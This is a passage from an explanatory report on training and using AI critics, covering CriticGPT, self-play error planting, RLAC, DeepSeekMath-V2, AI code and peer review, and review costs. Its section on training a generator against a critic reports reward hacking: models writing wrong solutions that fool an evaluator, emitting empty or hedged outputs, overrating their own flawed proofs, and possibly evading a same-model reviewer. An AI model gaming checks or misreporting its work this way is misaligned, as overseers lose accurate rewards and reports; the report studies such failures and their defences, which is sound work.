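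The usual method for training a critic is reinforcement learning. The model reviews many pieces of work, a program or another model gives each review a score called the reward, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires work whose faults are already known. The reward must also be lower when the critic invents a fault, or the critic will learn to object to everything.

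### Stating the faults a model can detect

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler method, imitation. People wrote critiques of short summaries, and models of several sizes learned to write similar ones. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game.

People asked to list a summary's flaws found about 50% more when they could see the model's critiques. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in the summary, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers considered about the same share of people's criticisms valid in both cases (71% with the critiques, 73% without), so the extra ones were not mostly false.

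Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the faults it can detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used its written critiques, after a person had judged how serious each criticism was. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing by the critiques, the model is detecting something it doesn't put into words.

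On summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The estimates also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Unstated faults may explain only part of the gap on summaries, since a model could learn to recognise the style of people who tend to write poor summaries and predict a flaw without finding one.

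### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The training had four main steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
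2. The same contractors compared three AI critiques of the code with their own description of the bug. They rated each for completeness, for whether it caught the bug, for invented or trivial complaints, and overall.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

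The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the contractors knew what a good critique had to mention. On unmodified code they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in an automatic evaluation. The only penalty for an invented bug was a lower rating from the contractor, who might not notice that it was invented.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. ChatGPT without special training as a critic also beat the contractors. By a rough extrapolation, a model without that training would have needed about 30 times the initial training compute to match CriticGPT.

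CriticGPT also showed how closely catching bugs and inventing them are linked. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest

reward-model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so a developer can adjust the balance without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for helping people rate ChatGPT's answers.

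Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than contractors produced alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by checking its findings.

CriticGPT couldn't open other files in a project, and OpenAI later judged it unsuitable for practical use. Newer critics rely less on human ratings and more on faults that a program can confirm. For example, *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a small Qwen model to notice when an answer misquotes a table. The model first learns to imitate a stronger model's reviews, then goes through reinforcement learning with verified labels. Without the imitation stage, its output was malformed.

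### Self-Play Critic

Paying people to insert bugs is slow, and the bugs may become too easy as critics improve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *SPC* (2025), gave this work to a model. (This is a different Chen from the one who tested models on false steps in their own working.) Their method, Self-Play Critic, uses two copies of a small Qwen model. One plants errors in solutions to mathematics problems and the other looks for them. Both begin with some training on solutions whose steps people have marked as right or wrong. A round of the game then works as follows:

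1. Another model, the solver, works through a problem step by step.
2. The planter rewrites one correct step so that it contains an error. In one case, the binary number 1011001 is 1121 in base 4, and the planter changed this to 11121.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counts only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered step.
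4. The critic judges a mixture of altered and correct steps.

The critic receives a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so the penalty for rejecting a correct step is the same as for missing an error. The planter receives +1 if the critic misses a working error and −1 otherwise.

The table shows the critic's progress on two sets of solutions marked by people. ProcessBench accuracy is an average over right and wrong steps.

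| Stage | ProcessBench accuracy | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The untrained Qwen model scored 62.8% on ProcessBench, so the preparatory training contributed slightly more than the game did. On PRM800K, the first round made the critic stricter. It caught more errors but rejected 41% of the correct steps, up from 32%. The second round reversed this and brought false rejections down to 25%. On a third set, DeltaBench, the critic accepted more correct steps after the first round but caught fewer errors. Equal rewards therefore don't guarantee a stable balance between missed errors and false rejections.

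The planter and the critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the new planter fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from that contest lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers raised accuracy to 77.7% by matching the new planter against the old critic instead, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

Using the solver to confirm errors avoids human labelling, but the critic never sees mistakes from which the solver sometimes recovers, even though a reader would want to know about them. The check is still essential, because when the researchers stopped penalising the planter for failed errors, only 12.1% of its altered steps derailed the solver, about half the usual rate.

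A later system with a similar design needed even more safeguards. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewarded a generator for writing false statements that were hard for a detector to catch. The generator could also earn the reward by writing true statements, so the researchers added checks that each statement was false. The generator then began to give trivial answers or refuse to answer, so they added a penalty for that too.

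### RLAC

Self-Play Critic trains a critic on deliberately produced errors. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, 2025) trains its critic on the generator's own mistakes and trains the generator at the same time.

The method starts from the fact that work is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. Let R(c) be 1 if the work meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. Then

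work is fully correct if the minimum of R(c) over all c is 1.

Checking every requirement takes a lot of effort for a biography with thirty facts, and is impossible for code that has to handle endless different inputs. The critic therefore names the one requirement that the work is most likely to fail, such as getting a particular date right or handling a particular input. An outside check then tests whether the work fails it. For biographies, a program compares the fact with Wikipedia.

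If the check confirms the failure, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed, so the critic gets nothing for inventing a fault. Training then makes each model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored 1 and less likely to produce outputs like those that scored 0.

The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. The alternatives were to check every fact or use a fixed reward model that scores the whole biography without looking anything up.

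| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Outside checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was only slightly more accurate than checking everything, but it used less than a fifth of the checks. The main benefit of a good critic in these experiments is that it makes resource-intensive checking practical. Results were similar in programming. A Qwen model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 with RLAC and to 55.9 with a method that ran all the available tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while the other method ran about 7.86 million.

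### DeepSeekMath-V2

A written mathematical proof has no outside check as simple as a test input or a Wikipedia page. A developer can reward the critic for reaching the right verdict, but a right verdict doesn't show that the faults the critic lists are real.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Critic-RM. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten critiques of each of two answers, with a score in each critique. The researchers kept the pairs of answers for which the average scores agreed with people's preference, had the model select or summarise the best critiques, and trained it to write a critique before giving its final score. The trained model reached 90.5% accuracy on a benchmark of choosing the better answer, compared with 86.4% after training on the same preferences without critiques. But the human-preference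 filter checks only the scores, so critiques that give invented reasons can pass if their scores favour the right answer.

DeepSeekMath-V2 deals with this problem directly. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. At first, its reward was

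R = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|),

where "format" is 1 if the review has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it is trying to prove. A critic that misses this but invents a mistake in the algebra can still predict 0 and receive the full reward.

To close this loophole, the researchers trained a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the proof and the critic's review, and judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. It learned this from experts' ratings of reviews. The critic's reward then became

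R = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × quality of the review.

The review with the invented algebra mistake now earns no reward if the second checker rates it 0. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted scores as accurately as before. But the second checker supplied both quality figures, and the critic had trained on its ratings, so some of the gain may come from reviews that score higher with the second checker without being more truthful.

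The trained critic then helped to train a generator. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well as good proofs:

R = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment).

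A wrong proof earns 0 if the generator rates it as perfect, and 0.24 if the generator honestly admits the error and explains it well. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, and the most by fixing it first.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. The critic reviews each new proof many times, and the second checker examines every review that reports a fault. If the second checker confirms enough reviews with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

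The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. These results took a lot of computing, with 64 proofs per problem, 64 reviews of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. No comparable run omitted the second checker, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

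The same model wrote and reviewed all the proofs in these contests. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. So suitable training can make a model a useful critic of its own work, at least in a field where experts can say what counts as a fault.

Pointing out a real fault may not help if the generator can't repair it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a criticism only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator follows the advice, and that aspect of the work improves. *ReCrit* (2026) trains on the change from the first answer to the revised one, and treats a right answer that becomes wrong after criticism as a failure. Both designs address the harmful revisions described in the previous section.

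### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained a code reviewer for everyday use as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its programming models of late 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value by this formula:

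value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is worth making if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. For a fault that would waste only 15 minutes, the chance must be more than 75%. Under the formula, precision therefore matters less for serious faults, so a reviewer should mention a doubtful but serious security flaw and leave out a doubtful naming problem.

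GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Dedicated training improved its performance further. Users can also instruct the model on how much to report, from only faults that are certain and critical to everything it finds.

OpenAI wants the opposite balance in the automatic checks it uses to train code generators. A false alarm during training doesn't waste a programmer's time, but a missed error may teach the generator to repeat it, so the checks can be oversensitive. They can also use extra information about the task that a reviewer of real projects doesn't have. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using the same critic for training and for reviewing real projects.

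Programmers using the reviewer changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Like Cursor's similar measure, this is only a rough guide to precision. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but the engineers found it hard to assess code they didn't maintain. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the project, Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment as wrong and finding after an hour's work that it was right. Human ratings like those used to train CriticGPT become less reliable as bugs become harder to confirm.

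OpenAI has since added more specialised reviewers. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes a security review separate from the general one, and review rules that users can write themselves. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that the company extended its security service in September 2026 to review new code continuously and prepare fixes.

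### Training a generator against a critic

When a critic supplies the reward for a generator, the generator is rewarded for anything the critic accepts, both good work and work with faults the critic misses. Researchers use the term reward hacking for a model raising its reward without doing the task better. Pan and colleagues saw a judge's scores drift away from human ratings when a model only revised essays several times, and training offers far more opportunity for this.

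In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but after long training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes".

People often reply that outside checks can prevent this. In the same study, the collapse did not happen when the evaluator received the true answer for just 1% of the prompts. This is encouraging for work in which a small part is easy to verify, though the study tested reasoning problems with definite answers.

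A better critic also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak checker peaked at a score of 0.293 at step 200 and then declined. A model trained against a stronger checker had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. But a panel of other models rejected between 15% and 28% of the requirements that the stronger checker had newly counted as met. This share didn't grow during training, so the model didn't seem to be increasingly exploiting the checker's errors.

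The other common reply is that the critic should keep learning, so that the generator can't learn to make errors that a fixed critic misses. *RLAC* tests this by freezing the critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. That alone is weak evidence, because the share would also fall if the generator made fewer errors. The generator trained against the frozen critic scored slightly lower on HumanEval, at 92.1% against 93.3%, but this is a difference of two problems out of 164.

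The biographies provide better evidence. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic that keeps learning, random verdicts from the outside check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the frozen critic, the generator avoided errors partly by stating fewer facts. This produced the highest share of correct facts, so judging by that column alone would lead to the wrong choice of method. The last row shows that continued learning does not help without a reliable outside check.

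Training the generator and critic together can also fail in new ways. *$V_1$* (2026) describes two failures that can occur when one model learns both to write solutions and to score them. The model may give every solution a score of 0.5, which is never very wrong. Or it may write empty solutions, because they are easy to identify as incorrect and earn it a high reward for judging. The researchers prevented the first failure by giving no reward for undecided scores, and traced the second to training on pairs in which both solutions were wrong.

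Developers can also look for a critic's weaknesses before training a model against it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known flaws in an AI judge a model will learn to exploit, so that developers can reject a vulnerable judge.

OpenAI's reviewer and the generator it checks are the same underlying model. Trębacz acknowledges that this could lead the generator to write code that avoids detection. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human code. When the reviewer had less time to think, its recall also fell faster on Codex's code. Both differences may have explanations other than evasion, such as subtler bugs, and OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But it says it has no clean way to measure evasion. A critic from another developer would be a sensible extra check,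 because the generator has had no training against it.

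## Reviewing research papers, where no test can be run

A reviewer who doubts a program can run it, but has no equivalent test for a research paper's argument. The reviewer can still check some parts of the paper firmly, for example by redoing a sum or opening a cited source. These checks don't settle whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion, and researchers disagree about how large a sample should be or how original a paper must be. The worst fault may also be something the paper leaves out, which a reviewer can't find by looking for errors in the text.

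### Planting errors in real papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested only errors that someone can check objectively. For each of their 30 papers, they kept a clean copy and made three faulty ones. Almost every faulty copy had one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error. The errors had three levels of severity. A subtle one changed a ratio in the abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body of the paper still gave 0.34. A blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140.

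Twelve AI reviewers reviewed the copies. Eight were the set-ups compared earlier: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, each used with both the one-sentence request and the long prompt. Three were publicly available reviewers. The last was the researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In SKEPTHICAL, Claude and Gemini each write a general report, a GPT model merges the two, and another GPT model reads the paper without a checklist. Claude and GPT-5.5 separately list the figures to check, and a program does the arithmetic where the lists agree. The system tests the equations with computer algebra. It also downloads the cited papers, and Gemini checks up to 13 claims against them.

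The table shows the share of errors caught by SKEPTHICAL and its closest rivals, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. The "short prompt" is 471 words long and names the four kinds of error with brief examples. The last column shows what share of a reviewer's complaints about the clean copies were clearly false.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False alarms |
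|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 47%, 53% | 80%, 91% | 74%, 78% | 82%, 84% | 71%, 77% | 3%, 4% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18%, 58% | 80%, 91% | 76%, 91% | 73%, 84% | 61%, 81% | 3%, 13% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 29%, 42% | 89%, 96% | 90%, 91% | 69%, 76% | 69%, 76% | 17%, 21% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27%, 60% | 91%, 87% | 71%, 71% | 56%, 76% | 61%, 73% | 3%, 7% |

The public reviewers did worse. One from Stanford caught 41% of the astrophysics errors, and two small models trained on paper reviews caught less than 3% in either field.

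SKEPTHICAL had a significantly higher total than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt in astrophysics, but not in machine learning. It led GPT-5.5 with the short prompt by less than two points in both fields, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its clearest advantage was on astrophysics citations, but even there it often missed an error because it had never selected the claim for checking.

SKEPTHICAL also raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5 with the short prompt. But most of the short prompt's extra false alarms on astrophysics were about mathematics, and SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module was used to determine which mathematical complaints were false. This may have favoured SKEPTHICAL, because its complaints had already been through that module.

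None of this shows that mixing models from different developers is worthwhile at equal cost. SKEPTHICAL cost $2.41 per paper, over four times the average for a single model with the long prompt ($0.55). Zubeldia and colleagues did not test a system of similar cost built from one developer's models. Claude Code with the long prompt came closest, at about $1.73. Its detection rate for the astrophysics errors was 10 points lower, but SKEPTHICAL also had to run checks that Claude Code could skip.

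#### Did the judges favour their own family?

Three models, one from each of the same three developers, judged whether a report had found each planted error, and the majority decided. A judge that preferred its own family's writing might credit that family with too many detections. To test this, the researchers took the eight reviewers built on a single family and calculated

difference = detection rate according to the judge from the same family − average rate according to the other two judges.

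The average was −1.4 percentage points on astrophysics and −0.2 on machine learning. Favouritism would have made it positive, so the judges did not favour their own families by any amount that mattered. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions on one paper without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel gave credit that the researcher would have refused.

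The judges had an easy task because they had an answer key giving the exact error to look for. That leaves little room for the self-preference that other studies found when models judged quality. The judges agreed with each other much less on general complaints about the clean copies, for which there was no answer key.

### What a pool of reviewers still misses

Other tests give more support to using several models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain across eight subject areas, from 71.6% for the best single set-up to 83.3% for six models together.

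Litvak also ran the same models three times and reports that the repeats found no additional errors. This suggests the gain came from using different models, which fits Song's finding that outside critics did better than Claude on Claude's technical documents. But Song's second Claude session found errors the first had missed, so repeating a review with the same model can sometimes help.

The eleven systems in Litvak's results made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or about 360 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. Many were presumably duplicates, but a reader who wants the benefit of pooling the systems still has to sort through them.

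All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing the planned analysis before collecting data) and about reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many measures and reported only those that worked, yet no system raised this. A checklist could include an item for such statements.

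### Feedback on human reviews at ICLR

In late 2024, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had a model criticise the human reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting, rather than the papers themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The model looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, and the feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

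Claude Sonnet 3.5 did all the work, in separate passes:

1. Two passes read the paper and the review, and each wrote feedback.
2. A third merged the two lists.
3. A fourth, the critic, checked the merged feedback for accuracy and clarity and removed anything superficial or nitpicking.
4. A fifth put the result into a standard format.

Before the system posted any feedback, further prompts tested whether it was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to the original comment and had the right format. If the feedback failed any of these tests, the system ran the whole process once more. If it failed again, the reviewer received nothing, which happened for 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews needed no feedback.

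The researchers randomly assigned papers to have all, half or none of their reviews eligible for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, 26.6% were later revised, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of only 14 words more than control reviews, since most reviewers changed nothing. Authors' replies were 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

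Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows that taking the advice usually helped, but the average review may have improved much less.

The system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. This requirement probably prevented false accusations but let some real misunderstandings go unflagged. The experiment had no group that received feedback from a single pass, so the separate critic's contribution is unknown.

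### Results from conferences in 2026

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate passes. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

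In a test with 783 planted errors, the full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Of the errors about a paper's significance, the pass devoted to them caught 53%, but the final review included only 45%. Combining and revising the findings lost some real errors, so the original lists are worth keeping.

In an optional survey, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and the people supervising them, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, which may have influenced their answers.

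ICML, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores or decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. Because neither policy allowed a model to act as a critic, and many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment is better evidence about policies than about AI reviews. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model.

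NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* is designed to test AI assistance more directly. Some reviewers work alone, some can question a model freely, and others receive structured guidance on how to use it. The people assessing the reviews don't know which group each came from.

### Technical validity and novelty

AI reviewers are better at finding technical problems than at noticing that a paper adds little. Shin, Tang and colleagues compared eight models with human experts on nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected (*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, 2025). They sorted the criticisms by subject and used F1 to measure how often a model and the experts criticised the same aspect of a paper. For three of the models, F1 was 0.95 on technical validity and between 0.01 and 0.12 on novelty.

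The 0.95 overstates how well the models agreed with the experts, because a model could match them by raising any problem of validity, even a different one, and almost every review raises some. The low figure for novelty is more informative, because the models often praised a paper's novelty but hardly ever criticised it. They were also far too generous overall. The strictest recommended rejecting only 28% of these papers, all of which had in fact been rejected.

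Those models are old, but newer evidence shows a smaller gap in the same direction. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of more than 11,000 papers with reviews by Gemma 3, a fairly small open model. About 45% of the weaknesses that humans raised concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or limitations, compared with 38% of those the model raised. In a test on 600 papers, telling the model to concentrate on these matters raised its share by only three percentage points. The instruction also made the model argue its criticisms much more elaborately, so a review can sound more expert even when the faults it raises are no more important. A model classified the weaknesses, and its labels agreed only moderately well with human labels.

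Larger models may do better, but weak judgement of novelty and significance was also the most common complaint specific to the AI reviews in the written comments at AAAI. Part of the difficulty is that showing work is new takes different evidence from showing it isn't. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, counts a claim that work is new as supported if a search finds no close match, but counts a claim that it isn't new as fully supported only if a specific earlier paper backs it up. A user should therefore ask the critic to name the earlier paper when it judges work not to be new, and should trust a judgement that work is new only as much as the search behind it.

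### Asking for faults and checking them

A reader can make findings easier to check by asking for the exact words at fault. Suppose a short paper contains this passage:

> Forty students chose either a nap or a quiet walk after lunch, then tried to memorise 30 words. We removed four students who did not finish. On average, the nappers recalled 18 words and the walkers 15. Napping therefore improves memory. Ortiz (2019) found the same effect in children.

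The request to the critic could be:

> List only faults in this paper, with no summary or praise. For each one, quote the exact words at fault and give your reason in one sentence. If something is missing, quote the passage where it belongs. If you find no faults, say so.

Suppose the critic returns five findings. The reader first searches the paper for each quotation, then checks the reason.

| Quoted words | Critic's reason | What the reader finds | Decision |
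|---|---|---|---|
| "Napping therefore improves memory" | The students chose their own activity, so the groups may have differed from the start | The first sentence confirms this | Real fault |
| "We removed four students who did not finish" | The paper doesn't say which group they were in | Nothing in the text, tables or appendix gives the groups | Real omission |
| "the nappers recalled 18 words" | The paper gives no figure for the walkers | The same sentence gives 15 | False alarm |
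| "every student slept for an hour" | The walkers didn't sleep | These words aren't in the paper | Discard |
| "found the same effect in children" | Ortiz studied adults | The paper alone can't settle this | Open Ortiz's paper |

SKEPTHICAL applies a similar rule in one of its checks on numbers, discarding any finding whose quotation isn't in the paper. The rule catches invented passages, but a finding can quote the paper accurately and still give a bad reason, as the third finding does. To check a claim that the paper omits something, the reader has to search the whole paper, since the detail may be in a footnote or a table.

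If the critic had objected that 36 students are too few, the reader could easily confirm the quotation but would find the objection much harder to judge. They would need to know how much memory scores usually vary, how small an effect would still matter and what researchers in the field accept as adequate evidence.

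## Costs, and choosing between a second model and a hostile checklist

A critic can overlook the small sample in the napping paper because it never considered the sample size, or because it lacked the knowledge to judge how many students a memory study needs. A checklist question about sample size fixes only the first problem. A second model may have the missing knowledge and different standards for good work. It may also check different things, but the user can't choose which.

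### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why the critic missed the fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation anchored it | It defends a fix that it proposed an hour ago | A fresh session |
| It overlooked the fault by chance | It catches a wrong date in one review out of three | The same review again, in another fresh session |
| It neglects that type of fault | It never asks who received the library's questionnaire | A checklist question |
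| It lacked information about the task | It doesn't know that the program has to run on an old server | The original request, or a note of the requirements |
| Its knowledge is missing or wrong | It believes that *Varghese* is a real decision | The source itself, or a different model |
| It has the same habits as the generator | It accepts a muddled explanation that it would have written too | A different model, or a human reader |

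A user can often find out why a model missed a fault by asking about it directly in a fresh session, for example "How did the library choose the people it asked, and could that affect the result?" If the model now explains the problem, it is capable of finding it, and a checklist question should catch similar faults in future. If it still finds nothing wrong, a longer checklist is unlikely to help. Because the question hints at a problem, the user can also ask it about a sound survey, and if the model objects to both surveys, it hasn't identified the fault.

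For a plain matter of fact, opening the source is better than asking a second model, since two models can share a wrong belief.

### Price and delay

Anthropic's documentation for Code Review still gives the averages from its launch, $15 to $25 and about 20 minutes per review. According to the documentation, the price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the code and the number of suspected bugs that need checking. A team can have the tool review a change once or after every upload, which for five uploads would cost about $75 to $125. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts average spending on Claude Code in large organisations at about $13 per developer per active day, so one review usually costs more than a developer's daily use.

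InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that some developers doubted whether this price and delay were practical for busy teams. The terms have since become more flexible. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), the tool is now generally available, with quick, standard and deep reviews, and eligible enterprise customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits to spend within 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* explains that customers can also set a monthly limit and see their own average cost per review. That average is a better guide to their costs than the published one. Reviews may also be faster now. A blog post by claudenews (2026), *Anthropic's code review push looks useful*, puts them at six to ten minutes, but the figure is second-hand.

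Other companies charge per person. VibeTested's *CodeRabbit* (2026) lists the CodeRabbit reviewer at $24, $48 or $72 per user per month with annual billing, so one user's month on the cheapest plan costs about as much as one of Anthropic's reviews. Which is better value also depends on whether each reviewer finds the faults that matter.

Any such comparison dates quickly. Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026), published by a company that competes in this market, found that between April and June, three of five vendors changed how they charge. In June, GitHub (2026) reported cutting the cost of its Copilot reviews by about 20% with no loss of quality, partly by giving the reviewer better tools for searching code. New models can raise costs. Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, report that the model caught about 4% more labelled bugs in CodeRabbit's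 tests, but at a premium price.

A simple review in a fresh session is much cheaper than any of these. InfoQ quotes an AI researcher's estimate that $15 to $25 pays for around three million tokens. The reviewer in Song's protocol reads about 5,000 tokens, which would cost about three cents at that rate, plus the cost of writing out its findings. Several agents searching a large program do far more work, but someone reviewing a five-page report doesn't need them.

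Delay matters less than price when choosing between one model and two. Two reviews of the same draft can run in parallel, so the second adds waiting time only if it is slower than the first.

### Confidentiality and upkeep

Using a second model usually means sending the unpublished paper, the client's contract or the source code to another company, which a checklist for a model already in use avoids. Anthropic's tool needs permission to read a project's whole code repository to review a change. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool is still in preview and is unavailable to organisations that use the company's zero-data-retention setting or its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An organisation with strict data rules may therefore be unable to use a particular reviewer.

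GitHub's Rubber Duck offers critic models from two developers inside one product, which may remove the need for a separate contract, though the customer should still ask who processes the text. An open model running on the organisation's own computers keeps the work in-house, but is useful only if it critiques well enough.

Instructions also need maintenance, because every missed fault is a reason to add another checklist item. Anthropic warns that a long file of review instructions dilutes the rules that matter most. It suggests leaving out anything that automatic checks already enforce, and telling the tool to report only important findings in reviews after the first.

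A team with two reviewers has to keep two sets of instructions consistent and test both when either model changes. It may need two sets even when both reviewers come from one supplier. Anthropic's hosted reviewer follows a file called REVIEW.md, but the review command that programmers run on their own machines doesn't read it. A team that adds a rule to that file may wrongly assume that both reviewers apply it.

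### When another pass is worth its cost

AI World quotes Anthropic's argument for its price: "the cost of a shipped bug dwarfs $20 per review". This is often true, but it leaves out the chance that the review finds nothing new and the time people spend on its false alarms. A fuller rule is to add a pass if

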